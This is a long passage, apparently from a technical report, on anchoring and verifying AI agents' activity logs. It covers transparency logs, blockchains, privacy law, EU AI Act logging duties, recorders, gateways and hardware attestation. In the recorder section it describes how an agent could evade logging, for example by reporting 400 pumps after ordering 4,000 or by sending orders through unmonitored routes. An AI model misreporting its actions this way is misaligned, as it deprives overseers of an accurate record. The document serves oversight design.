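5. Programs called monitors download the entries, recompute the root and compare it with the signed one. Website owners search the entries for certificates in their own names.

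The purchasing agent's log heads could go into a similar log, but not into a Certificate Transparency log. Those logs accept only certificates from recognised issuers, because otherwise anyone could flood them with entries. A blockchain discourages flooding by charging fees. The operator of a general-purpose log needs some other limit, such as customer accounts, which also lets the operator refuse customers.

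### One wrong bit

Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate company DigiCert, failed in June 2021. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how Ayer's monitor detected the fault. At 01:02 UTC on 30 June, the monitor computed a root from the log's first 65,569,149 entries that didn't match the one DigiCert had signed. Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066 and tried flipping each bit of its digest in turn. Flipping one bit produced a digest that matched the signed tree, so a hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed that bit before DigiCert signed the tree.

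DigiCert could not repair the log without either breaking SHA-256 to find a certificate that matched the faulty digest or signing a second root for the same number of entries, as a dishonest log would. Google's monitoring had also found the problem, and *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) announced the log's retirement without blaming DigiCert. Websites were unaffected because browsers already required each certificate to carry timestamps from two to five logs, depending on how long the certificate was valid.

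Logs fail fairly often. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log. In six cases, the log signed a promise to include a certificate but never included it. In four, it signed tree heads that contradicted each other, once because the operator had reused the log's key for a test. Ayer attributes none of the failures to a dishonest operator, though the causes of four are unknown. He estimates that simpler storage and better safeguards would have prevented 12 to 18 of the failures. A manufacturer that relies on such logs should send every head to at least two of them.

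Somebody also has to check the log for false entries. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate issuer called Fina created twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in public logs, and Cloudflare runs both logs and a monitoring service for its customers. Cloudflare still missed them because its system didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses and it hadn't turned on alerts for all its own domain names. Outsiders told it about the problem in September 2025. A pump supplier with no security department would probably be worse at monitoring a log than Cloudflare was.

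### Witnesses

Monitors can catch a log operator who changes past entries, but they may miss one who shows different people different versions of the log. For this reason, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of the standard, tells users to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Witnesses reduce that trust. A witness is an independent computer that stores the last tree head it signed for each log. When a log produces a new head, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs the head only if the new tree extends the old one. The logging project Sigsum has an interface that returns the latest head with these signatures. Because a witness stores only one head per log and never reads the entries, it does little work, but it also won't detect if the manufacturer stops submitting heads for a week.

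If verifiers accept a head only when *k* out of *n* witnesses have signed it, two conflicting heads can both be accepted only if at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses sign both. Under a three-of-five rule, one dishonest witness is enough, because it can sign each head alongside a different pair of honest witnesses. A four-of-five rule raises the number to three, but verifiers could not accept new heads if two witnesses went offline. The one-third figure for proof-of-stake blockchains comes from the same arithmetic, with *k* equal to two-thirds of *n*. A witnessed log therefore gives much the same protection against forking as a blockchain, using a handful of computers whose owners are publicly known.

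### Sigstore's log of model signatures

Sigstore already uses a transparency log for AI models, and its *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the recommended process. At the end of training, the training software uses a login token to prove its identity or the developer's to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority returns a short-lived certificate, the software signs the model, and the signature and certificate go into the public log. The developer then uploads the model with an inclusion proof, so that users can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

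The log mainly serves to expose rogue insiders. If an employee of the developer used the company's signing identity to release a doctored model, the signature would appear in the log, and the company could see that it had not released that model. This works only if the company checks the log for its own name, which Cloudflare failed to do.

The person verifying a model has to type in the signer identity they expect and the login provider that vouches for it. The pump expert should get that identity from the model's developer, because if it came from the manufacturer, the program might confirm a valid signature by the manufacturer's staff.

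### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple checks its log before any data leaves the user's device. Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a request goes through these steps:

1. Apple publishes digests of all the software in each release in an append-only transparency log.
2. The user's device asks for servers, and a load balancer that doesn't know who the user is offers a small group of them.
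3. Each server sends a remote attestation of the software it has loaded.
4. The device looks for that software in the log and encrypts the request only for servers that pass.
5. The server answers the request and deletes the user's data.

A server running unlisted software cannot read users' requests. Apple could still list harmful software, but doing so would leave permanent evidence, because nobody can remove a release from the log without detection. Apple promises to publish each release for inspection within 90 days of logging it, so software could handle requests for nearly three months before researchers saw it.

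Researchers can check the log's consistency and run the published releases on a Mac with tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Apple also offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Logged software can still have flaws. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reports that a researcher used an error in a server's start-up checks to divert data linked to AI requests.

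In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a second append-only record, a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, which is meant to guard against supply-chain tampering. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) explains that Apple tracks each physical component itself and doesn't rely on Google's attestation. Only Apple maintains the ledger, which makes it closer to a transparency log than to a blockchain.

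For any component that could leak user data, the attestation also depends on at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who compromised only Intel or only Google could not fake it. But Husain and Nguyen (2026) point out in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* that users now depend on more companies' chips, firmware and supply chains. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full protections over the summer. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that Apple would have fought in court, which no one can learn from a log of software and hardware.

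### What users still have to take from Apple

Apple writes the server software, approves it, runs the log and writes the phone software that checks the log. It has commissioned an outside audit of the system that prepares the servers, but the design still depends on Apple at every step.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested some of this from the outside in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. Apple's devices did use the published protocol, and the model's answers showed no sign of depending on earlier requests. However, Apple has released only part of the source code, and outsiders cannot rebuild the shipped programs from it to check that they match. The servers also behaved differently from the documentation. They accepted a "one-time" access token two to five times and skipped a signature check that appears in the published code. Reading the published code is therefore not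 enough to know what the servers do, although these faults concern access to the service and don't show that Apple kept anyone's data.

Husain and Nguyen built a small imitation of PCC to show that transparency logs also have a different limit, since a listing identifies which program ran but not what data it keeps. Their client accepted any listed program. Two photo-processing programs were both in the log, passed the same checks and returned identical pictures for 27 photographs. One of them also kept about 48 KB of data per photograph, from which the researchers could rebuild the program's 64 × 64-pixel input almost perfectly. They don't suggest that Apple keeps such data.

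The manufacturer and the supplier could use Apple's approach by having the supplier's ordering system accept orders only from agent software that appears in a public log. This would stop a manager from secretly running a modified version for a week, but it would take a lot of engineering just to protect pump orders.

### Five ways to anchor, compared

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five options for an agent's log:

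| Option | Whom or what to trust | What the parties must agree on first | Cost per event | Does it survive the operator's failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | The operator | Not applicable | Zero | No |
| Signed digest | The signing key | Whose key counts | Negligible | If delivered |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Which log | Low | If copied elsewhere |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority | Low | If copied elsewhere |
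| Public blockchain | The chain keeps running | Nothing | Medium | The commitment does |

The table's ratings are judgements, since the researchers built and tested only the blockchain version. They are a little too unfavourable to transparency logs, because witnesses would spread trust beyond the log's operator. They are too favourable to blockchains, which also need honest validators and correct software, as Starknet's lost 18 minutes showed. The "medium" cost rating was right at the paper's gas prices but looks too high at late-2026 prices.

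Bindschaedler and colleagues qualify their most important claim, that a public blockchain needs no prior agreement. A verifier still has to learn from another source which contract and sender address count, and the parties need an arrangement for storing and disclosing the records. The parties have to settle all this, including which blockchain to check, before a dispute begins.

Two firms don't always need to agree on a timestamping authority in advance either. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, courts presume that a timestamp from an officially approved authority shows the correct time, even if neither firm had heard of the authority. A well-known log with witnesses in several countries might also persuade a court, even if neither firm had consulted the court beforehand.

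So the claim is true in a narrower form, which is that firms using a public blockchain don't have to agree on an organisation to trust. A sceptical supplier might suspect that a pump manufacturer had a friend at a timestamping company, but would find it hard to believe that the manufacturer had corrupted Ethereum's validators. Whichever anchor they use, the firms still have to agree before they trade on whose log counts.

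### Is a blockchain worth having?

Tricia Wang, who leads the Advanced AI Society, thinks the AI industry dismisses blockchains too quickly. In an interview reported in *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* (Roberts, 2026), she describes the usual answer to misbehaving agents as "trust me, bro", meaning that AI companies monitor their own agents. The alternative on offer is to trust an outside evaluator such as METR. Wang's group wants agents to prove that they are authorised to take each action, using decentralised tools that also prevent them from falsifying their logs. Roberts acknowledges that the idea may look self-serving because the group includes several prominent blockchain figures, but he notes that the Linux Foundation, which has no particular stake in cryptocurrency, houses the first version of the group's standard.

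Two arguments for a public chain are that it is neutral and that it resists censorship. A log operator can refuse an entry or close an account, whereas users of many rollups can bypass a sequencer that blocks their transactions. This would matter a lot to a whistleblower or a firm under sanctions. But a log operator has little reason to refuse a pump manufacturer's 32-byte digests, and the manufacturer could use another log if the operator did refuse them.

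A smart contract can also pay people to check. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, that operators deposit money that anyone could claim by proving fraud. For example, the manufacturer could deposit $20,000 and sign every log head it hands out. If the supplier and the auditor discovered that they held different signed heads for the same epoch, they could submit both to the contract and collect the money without going to court. This would give someone a reason to do the monitoring that Cloudflare neglected. The contract still could not pay out over a log that was false from the start.

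Bruce Schneier, who co-designed the log with changing keys, made the best-known case against blockchains in a 2019 *Wired* essay, *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology*. He argued that a blockchain mostly shifts trust from people and institutions to software and cryptography, and that people should ask whether it also improves the system. According to Roberts, Schneier now sits on the Advanced AI Society's advisory board, so he evidently doesn't think its project is hopeless.

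Bindschaedler and colleagues concede much of the sceptics' case. They write that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where two firms have already agreed on an auditor. With a blockchain, the firms would also have to keep an account funded, protect a key, and plan for outages like Sui's. The sceptics seem to be right about most firms that trade with each other regularly.

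### Choosing an anchor

Three questions settle most cases:

1. Could anyone outside the company challenge the log? If not, use a hash chain on write-once storage.
2. Do the possible challengers already accept some outside party? If so, give that party the log heads.
3. Can the company tell a stranger, before they trade, which log is its own? If so, a public blockchain may be worth the trouble.

For an internal audit, the manufacturer might want to catch a purchasing manager who briefly changes the system prompt. Write-once storage is enough for this if the manager cannot control it. The audit department should own the storage, and timestamping each day's log head would protect the department if someone later accused it of rewriting the records.

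If the manufacturer and supplier share an auditor, the agent can send its signed log head with every order, and the auditor can act as a witness. The auditor would keep the latest head and ask for a consistency proof before signing the next. This covers the pump order as soon as the supplier receives it, without waiting for an epoch to close. The two firms should also name a replacement in case the auditor goes out of business.

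Firms that have never dealt with each other have the best reason to use a public chain. If the supplier had never dealt with the manufacturer before March, the agent's first signed message should include the blockchain, the contract and the sender address, and the supplier should save that message. Without it, the supplier would do better to rely on the signed order for 4,000 pumps. A witnessed log would work nearly as well as a public chain if its witnesses were independent of both firms.

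## Off-chain evidence: storage, privacy and legal duties

The manufacturer publishes only 32 bytes per epoch, whichever anchor it chooses. The pump order stays on the manufacturer's servers, and the supplier's expert cannot learn the quantity without it.

### What remains when the data is gone

Nobody can rebuild a record from its digest alone. A 512-byte record has 2<sup>4096</sup> possible values, but SHA-256 has only 2<sup>256</sup> digests, so an average of 2<sup>3840</sup> records share each digest. Nearly all of those records are gibberish, but the digest is still far too small to hold the information in the original. The same is true of 140 GB of weights, on a much larger scale.

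If a company records a commitment to a log on the ledger and then loses the log in a disk failure, the ledger still shows that the company made the commitment, but not what the log contained. The ledger shows the same thing if the company still has the log and refuses to hand it over. The ledger entry does stop the company from denying that the log existed, and in many legal systems a court may assume that a missing document would have hurt the party that should have kept it.

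If the company loses only the payload, the Flight Recorder's event record still shows that the agent placed an order at 14:03. A lost Merkle proof matters less, because anyone with all 100 event records from the epoch can recompute it.

### Who keeps the copies

Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring doesn't make the evidence available. The operator has to agree separately with its trading partners or a regulator on where to store the records and when to disclose them. The supplier would have to make different assumptions under each arrangement:

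| Who holds a copy | What the supplier has to assume |
|---|---|
| Only the manufacturer | It will neither lose the records nor hide them |
| The supplier, in encrypted form | The manufacturer will hand over the keys, and the files contain the real records |
| A shared auditor, with the keys | The auditor is honest and will still exist when a dispute begins |
| A cloud company, in write-once storage | Somebody keeps paying the bill, and the manufacturer gives access |
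| A decentralised storage network | Enough nodes keep the data, and somebody keeps the keys |

The purchasing agent's log grows by 44 MB a day, or about 16 GB a year, so disk space is not an obstacle. Attached documents would add to that total.

If the supplier holds encrypted copies, the manufacturer cannot delete them and the supplier cannot read its competitors' quotes. But the supplier cannot tell whether it has received real records or random bytes. It could ask for the keys to 20 randomly chosen records. If one file in ten were junk, this check would have an 88% chance of finding at least one, but it would almost certainly miss a single bad file. For its own orders, the supplier should ask for the record and its key on the day of the sale, since it already knows what it sold.

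The expert can download an open-weight model again as long as some site hosts it. If the manufacturer has fine-tuned the model, it may have the only copy of that version, so it should store a second copy elsewhere. Whoever stores the records should also keep the rule for canonical serialization.

### Guessing what a digest hides

Nobody can feasibly run SHA-256 backwards, but anyone can run it forwards on a list of guesses. Suppose the purchasing agent rates the supplier's sales representative from 1 to 5, and its software hashes the single digit. An outsider who sees a digest beginning `4b227777` needs to try only five candidates:

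| Candidate rating | Start of its SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|
| 1 | `6b86b273` |
| 2 | `d4735e3a` |
| 3 | `4e074085` |
| 4 | `4b227777` |
| 5 | `ef2d127d` |

The rating is 4.

A longer record is no safer if most of it is predictable. Suppose a competitor knows everything in the pump order except the quantity, which is between 1 and 10,000. At one microsecond per hash, the competitor can try every quantity in a hundredth of a second. If the competitor also has to guess the price, in whole cents below $1,000, there are a billion combinations, which take about 17 minutes to try.

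The competitor would need the digest of that particular record. The epoch root on the blockchain is hard to test a guess against, because the competitor would have to guess all 100 records at once. But a Merkle proof contains digests of neighbouring records. In the four-record tree, the proof for record 3 includes the digest of record 4, so whoever receives the proof can test guesses about record 4.

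The Flight Recorder lets an auditor check an event record without seeing its payload, but the auditor may still be able to guess a short payload. The event record contains a digest of the unencrypted payload, so the auditor can hash each possible value and compare the results. A rating with five possible values would take at most five attempts, however well the company had encrypted it. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that the check reveals nothing about the event's content, which is too strong for short payloads. Logs in the IETF format, which hold digests in place of inputs and outputs, need protection from the same attack.

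The remedy is to add a secret random value, called a salt, before hashing:

digest = SHA-256(*r* || record)

If *r* is 32 random bytes, an outsider has to try up to 5 × 2<sup>256</sup> combinations instead of five. The company stores *r*, the salt, with the record and discloses both to the expert. The salt has to stay secret from outsiders, unlike a password's salt, which websites often store next to the hash. Each record needs its own salt, because if they all shared one, disclosing a single record would expose the rest to guessing. If the company loses the salt, it can no longer prove what the record contained.

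### One key per event

The supplier's expert needs to read the pump order but has no business reading the other 99 records in its epoch, which may include rival quotes. The Flight Recorder therefore encrypts each payload with a separate key. It derives the keys with HKDF, a standard function that computes new keys from a secret and a label and that nobody can feasibly reverse:

*K<sub>t</sub>* = HKDF(master secret, epoch *t*)

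*k<sub>t,i</sub>* = HKDF(*K<sub>t</sub>*, event *i*)

The company gives the expert *k<sub>t,i</sub>* to decrypt the pump order. This key does not help the expert find *K<sub>t</sub>* or the key for any other event.

Anyone who obtains the epoch key *K<sub>t</sub>* can compute all 100 event keys, because the event identifiers are in plain text. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this weakness and promise selective disclosure only in a cooperative audit. If a court ordered the company to hand over the epoch key, the supplier could read everything the agent did in those 100 seconds, and with the master secret it could read the entire log.

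The company could generate a random key for each event instead of having an epoch key. Storing 31.5 million 32-byte keys a year takes about 1 GB, which seems a small amount. A court could still demand every key, but a carelessly worded court order would be less likely to expose a whole epoch. The researchers suggest zero-knowledge proofs for compelled audits as future work. The company might then prove that a purchase order complied with its spending policy without revealing the purchase order.

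Encryption also leaves some patterns visible. If the recorder anchors after every 100 records, anyone watching the blockchain can see how busy the agent is. Anchoring on a fixed schedule hides this.

### Erasure and permanent ledgers

The log contains personal data, such as the name of the manager who approved an order and the sales representative's rating. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can have such data erased in many situations, except when it is needed for legal claims. Blockchains have no ordinary way to delete an entry.

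The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* on 7 July 2026. The guidelines treat a digest of personal data as personal data, even if it is salted and the original is stored elsewhere. Under them, hashing without a salt or secret key is generally not enough protection on a public blockchain, and a company cannot excuse itself by saying that deletion is technically impossible.

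According to the EDPB, once a company has deleted the salt or key held off-chain, nobody should be able to link the digest to the original data, provided that the salt was well chosen, no copy has leaked and the hash function remains secure. The digest still lets others check the rest of the chain. Whether the deletion satisfies an erasure request depends partly on whether anything else on the chain identifies the person.

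The guidelines are hard to apply to salted digests because one passage presents such digests as a way to reduce risk, while a later one advises against putting personal data on a blockchain in plain, encrypted or hashed form. The guidelines also don't cover Merkle roots. A root over 100 salted records seems to pose little risk for a record once the company has deleted that record and its salt, but a cautious company would treat the root as personal data until a regulator or court decides.

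The EDPB is more positive about commitments that are perfectly hiding, meaning that even unlimited computing power could not recover the data from them. One example is the Pedersen commitment:

*C* = *g<sup>m</sup>h<sup>r</sup>*

Here *m* is the data written as a number, *r* is a secret random number, and *g* and *h* are fixed public values. For every other possible *m*, some *r* gives the same *C*, so *C* alone reveals nothing about *m*. In a dispute, this same property is a weakness, because a company with a large quantum computer could find a second *r* and open a commitment to 4,000 pumps as 400. Salted SHA-256 gives a weaker guarantee of privacy but is probably the better choice for the pump order, where the company itself is the party likely to cheat.

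Deleting an event's key in the Flight Recorder does not erase the event if the company can derive the key again from the epoch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the company must destroy or re-encrypt the epoch-key material. By the same logic, the company could recompute the epoch key from the master secret. To erase one rating, it would have to save the other 99 event keys and the keys of every other epoch, then destroy both the epoch key and the master secret. If each event had an independent random key, the company would only have to delete that key and any backups of it.

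Even after the company destroys the encryption key, anyone with an unsalted digest of the rating could recover the rating in at most five guesses. Salting the digest and storing the salt inside the encrypted payload prevents this, because destroying the key then makes both the salt and the rating unreadable. The company must also track down any decrypted copies, including those it gave to auditors.

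Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected that the board overlooked the basic immutability of blockchains when its 2025 draft suggested that compliance might mean deleting an entire chain. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports that the final version changed very little. The suggestion remains for systems whose designers made no provision for deletion.

The EDPB also still prefers permissioned chains because they make it easier to allocate responsibilities, as it explains in its report on the consultation (EDPB, 2026). It accepts public chains only where public access is necessary for the purpose. A manufacturer that shared an auditor with its supplier would find it hard to argue this need.

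### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has its own rules on logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used to screen job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. An agent that only buys pumps is probably not classed as high-risk.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation (European Commission, *Article 12*). The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

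Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers (the organisations that use the system). Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

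None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex in July postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Log rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

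The articles do not require a blockchain or any form of tamper evidence. An ordinary database that its administrator can edit could meet the recording requirement in Article 12. Six months is short for a commercial dispute, because a contract claim can arise years later. If the pump agent were a high-risk system, the company could delete the March order in September, so the supplier should write a longer retention period into the contract.

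Logs may also need to record more than inputs, outputs and tool calls. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that these records are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, a log may show that a manager clicked "approve" but not whether the manager had seen the quantity.

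### What an anchored log adds in an audit or in court

An auditor can use an anchored log to test specific controls. Brömme suggests checking whether a person approved an action before the agent took it, and whether the command that ran matched the one approved. If the agent had permission to order 400 pumps and the log shows an order for 4,000, the auditor has found a fault that the company can no longer remove from the log. But a log showing that a company followed a control perfectly doesn't show that the control was well designed.

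Part of the benefit comes from the log's structured format, and an auditor would get that part without anchoring the log to a ledger. In one test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search of a plain log for safety checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant. A search of the structured records returned just that entry.

Anchored records can also help with incident reports. Under the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, Brömme explains, organisations in important sectors must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. If a company anchored its first alert on Monday morning, the anchor is evidence that it knew about the incident by then. The anchor cannot rule out that someone noticed the incident on Sunday, which a regulator may want to know.

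In court, the value of an anchored record depends on which side it supports. If the March log shows 4,000, the manufacturer will struggle to explain why its own record, unchanged since the sale, contradicts its defence. If the log shows 400, the anchor rules out a forgery made in June, but the manufacturer could have written the false number in March. The supplier would then need other evidence, such as the order message it received or emails about delivery.

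A judge also has to accept the technical evidence. Under EU law, courts cannot reject an electronic ledger merely because it is electronic, and they must presume that records in a "qualified" ledger are intact and in the right order. A qualified ledger must be run by approved providers. Ethereum is not, so a company that anchors its records there would still need an expert witness to explain the hashes and the blockchain. The supplier might also have to prove that the manufacturer's agent had authority to buy 4,000 pumps.

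## Whether the record matches what happened

A ledger preserves a false log entry just as it preserves a true one. Blockchain developers call this limitation the oracle problem, where an oracle is any outside party that supplies a blockchain with information about the world.

Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, quotes Mike Hearn, an early Bitcoin developer, who wrote in 2011 that Bitcoin's nodes cannot measure arbitrary conditions and so must rely on an oracle. Nodes can check a Bitcoin payment because it exists only on the blockchain, but they have no access to the emails, warehouses and bank accounts where a pump order exists.

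Developers have tried several ways to avoid having to trust oracles, the services that supply a ledger with outside data. A service called Oraclize could prove that data had arrived unaltered from a particular source, but not that the source was right. Another, Orisi, asked several reporters for the same fact, but the reporters could collude, or one person could pose as several reporters. Caldarelli concludes that such methods, including newer ones that use AI to filter the data, can make oracles more reliable but cannot remove the need to trust them.

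### False, missing and bypassed entries

Capture is the step at which an event enters the record. Suppose the agent really did order 4,000 pumps. Capture could have failed in any of these ways:

| What happened in March | What the log shows | What could reveal it in June |
|---|---|---|
| The recorder wrote 400 instead of 4,000 | An order for 400 | The supplier's copy of the order, or delivery and payment records |
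| The recorder received the order but never wrote it down | No order | A gap in the numbering, if the order already had a number; otherwise the supplier's copy |
| The order went out by a route that the recorder doesn't watch | No order | Records from the other route, such as a mail server's |

Checking the log alone can reveal a missing entry only if it leaves a gap, and it cannot reveal a false entry or a bypassed recorder. If the software numbers each event as it arrives and someone then drops event 51,204, the jump from 51,203 to 51,205 is visible. But if the software numbers only the events it keeps, the sequence looks complete even when events are missing.

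The expert therefore needs records that the manufacturer didn't write. The supplier has the order it received, but it too has an interest in the outcome. A haulage firm's delivery note or a bank's record of a deposit would be more convincing, because neither firm would gain much by lying about the pumps.

Logs can also contain events that never happened, such as a manager's approval that the company made up afterwards. Managers could prevent this by signing approvals with keys that the logging software cannot use. Operators also sometimes impersonate their agents. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites developers who did this for financial gain.

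Some researchers want to sign data closer to its physical source. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes a British research centre's plans, announced in November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant, to build tools that bind data to its source. It gives the example of a manufacturer's agent that cannot check a new supplier's claims about production and finances. Such tools could show that a particular warehouse scanner counted 4,000 pumps, but someone could still have pointed the scanner at the wrong pallets.

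### A recorder outside the agent's control

An agent that writes its own log can leave things out. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a separate program that keeps a Merkle-tree log of what agents do on their owner's computer. Zhang calls it a kernel, although it runs as an ordinary program outside the operating system.

An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks that the agent has permission and enough of its activity budget left. If so, PunkGo writes the action to the log and returns a receipt. Recording an action that changes something took about 1.3 milliseconds in Zhang's tests, and the program handled roughly 400 actions per second, compared with the one per second that the purchasing agent needs.

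Zhang lists completeness among PunkGo's guarantees, but this means only that PunkGo records every action an agent submits within its permissions and budget. In one test, an agent submitted 20 actions. PunkGo recorded the 15 permitted ones and rejected the other five without logging them. An auditor would probably most want to see the rejected ones, since an agent that keeps trying to exceed its permissions may be faulty or compromised. Zhang mentions logging rejections as an optional extension.

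PunkGo also doesn't carry out the actions. The agent runs a command itself and then submits digests of the input and output, along with a code showing whether the command succeeded. PunkGo checks the format of these values but not whether they match what happened. The purchasing agent could order 4,000 pumps and report 400, or not report the order at all.

This also weakens PunkGo's approval feature, which can hold an action until a person approves it. A submitted command has to include its result, so the agent has normally run the command before the hold begins. For example, a manager could reject a purchase order that the supplier had already received.

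A gateway, which makes the calls itself, would close most of these gaps. It would handle the pump order like this:

1. The agent sends the proposed order to the gateway.
2. The gateway gives the order a number and writes it to the log.
3. The gateway sends the order to the supplier, using a password that the agent doesn't have.
4. The gateway logs the supplier's reply.

If the gateway crashes between the second and third steps, the log will contain an order without a reply, and an investigator will know to ask the supplier about it. The agent must have no way to reach the supplier except through the gateway. If it can send email, it can order pumps that way, so the company would have to block the agent's other connections or route them through the gateway.

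Anyone who relies on the gateway's log has to trust the gateway's code, the people who administer its machine and the rules that block other routes. Zhang assumes that PunkGo's code is correct and excludes attackers with full control of the computer, who could stop the program, edit its database and rebuild the Merkle tree. Those assumptions are reasonable for someone monitoring an agent at home. In the pump dispute, however, the manufacturer has full control of the computer, and the supplier distrusts the manufacturer. The two firms could ask a neutral company to run the gateway, or use hardware that reports which software it is running.

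### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that is isolated from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the machine's owner. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that current server versions can protect an entire virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the manufacturer ran its gateway in one, the supplier could check it in these steps:

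1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial software. The resulting digest is the measurement.
2. The supplier sends a random number, called a challenge, so that the manufacturer cannot reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the challenge and a public key that the gateway has just created.
4. The supplier checks the signature through a chain of certificates that ends with the chip maker.
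5. The supplier compares the measurement with that of a published version of the gateway.

The gateway can then sign its log entries with the private key that matches the public key in the report. This connects each entry to the measured software, provided the private key never leaves the TEE.

The last step requires a trustworthy reference measurement. Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in TEEs, keeps digests of its firmware, virtual machine and model weights in a public code repository. According to its documentation, it also publishes the measurements of each release in a transparency log. The software its customers run, described on pkg.go.dev, fetches the latest release digest, checks where the release came from and compares its measurement with the running machine's. Ideally, outsiders can also rebuild the measured software from source and get the same measurement, but they cannot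 do this for Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

A 70-billion-parameter model normally runs on graphics chips (GPUs), so the supplier would want a report from those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes combining an Intel report on the virtual machine with an NVIDIA report on the GPU. The link between the Intel processor and the GPU is encrypted, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation succeeds. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory, where access controls keep other software from accessing them.

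The supplier has to request these reports in March, because by June the manufacturer may have restarted the machine with different software. The supplier should save each report together with the challenge it sent.

### Checking the weights as they load

The processor measures the software present at start-up, but the server loads the model's 140 GB of weights from disk afterwards. A basic attestation therefore doesn't cover the model. Tinfoil (2026) solves this with Modelwrap, a program that makes the measured software check the weights.

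Modelwrap packs the model's files into a read-only disk image divided into 4 KB blocks, about 34 million for a 140 GB model. It builds a Merkle tree over the blocks and puts the 32-byte root into the virtual machine's start-up settings, which the processor measures. Whenever the server reads a block, a standard Linux feature called dm-verity hashes the block and checks it against the root. If even one bit is wrong, the server gets an error instead of the block. Android phones have used the same feature to check their system software since 2013.

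Doctored weights would therefore never load, even if someone swapped the files after a signature check or planned to restore the originals later.

The tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image, or 1.1 GB for this model. Each node has up to 128 branches, so four levels cover all 34 million blocks. In Tinfoil's tests, loading a model from a fast drive took about 80% longer with the checks. Answering requests was no slower, because the weights were already in GPU memory by then.

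Anyone can run Modelwrap on a public model and compare the root with the one in the attestation. For a private model, outsiders can see only that the root hasn't changed. The supplier would then know that the manufacturer used the same fine-tuned model in March and June, but not what the fine-tuning did.

### Releasing a model's key only to approved software

Weight Custody Manifests use attestation to control who may unlock a model. The developer encrypts the weights, and a separate service, the key broker, holds the key. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the manifest lists the measurements of approved serving programs, and that the developer and the organisation that runs the broker both sign it.

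A server requesting the model's key receives a single-use challenge and replies with an attestation that includes a temporary public key. If the measurement is on the list, the broker encrypts the model's key with that public key, so a machine that passes on another server's attestation cannot decrypt it. The server must renew its permission at set intervals or stop serving and erase the key.

If the manufacturer ran a closed model on its own servers, the broker's records could help in a dispute, because they would show when an approved program received the key, and the manufacturer wouldn't control them.

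The scheme is at an early stage, and its specification has not reached version 1.0. In the foundation's demonstration, the broker released a key for an approved measurement and refused one for a modified program. The demonstration used made-up attestations and a placeholder key, so it tested the broker's decision but not the hardware protection.

### What attestation leaves open

A measurement taken at start-up doesn't cover what the software reads later. It stays the same if the purchasing manager edits a system prompt that arrives with each request, or if an attacker exploits a flaw in the running gateway. Modelwrap solves this problem for weights because they never change while the server runs, but it would not suit an agent's memory, which changes constantly.

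Approved software can also contain errors. Suppose the supplier sells pumps in boxes of ten, and the gateway logs the quantity before the ordering tool converts pumps into boxes. If the agent asks for 400 pumps and the tool skips the conversion, the log shows 400 but the supplier receives an order for 400 boxes, and every attestation is still valid. The Agentic AI Foundation similarly warns that if an approved program has a function for exporting model weights, attestation will not remove it.

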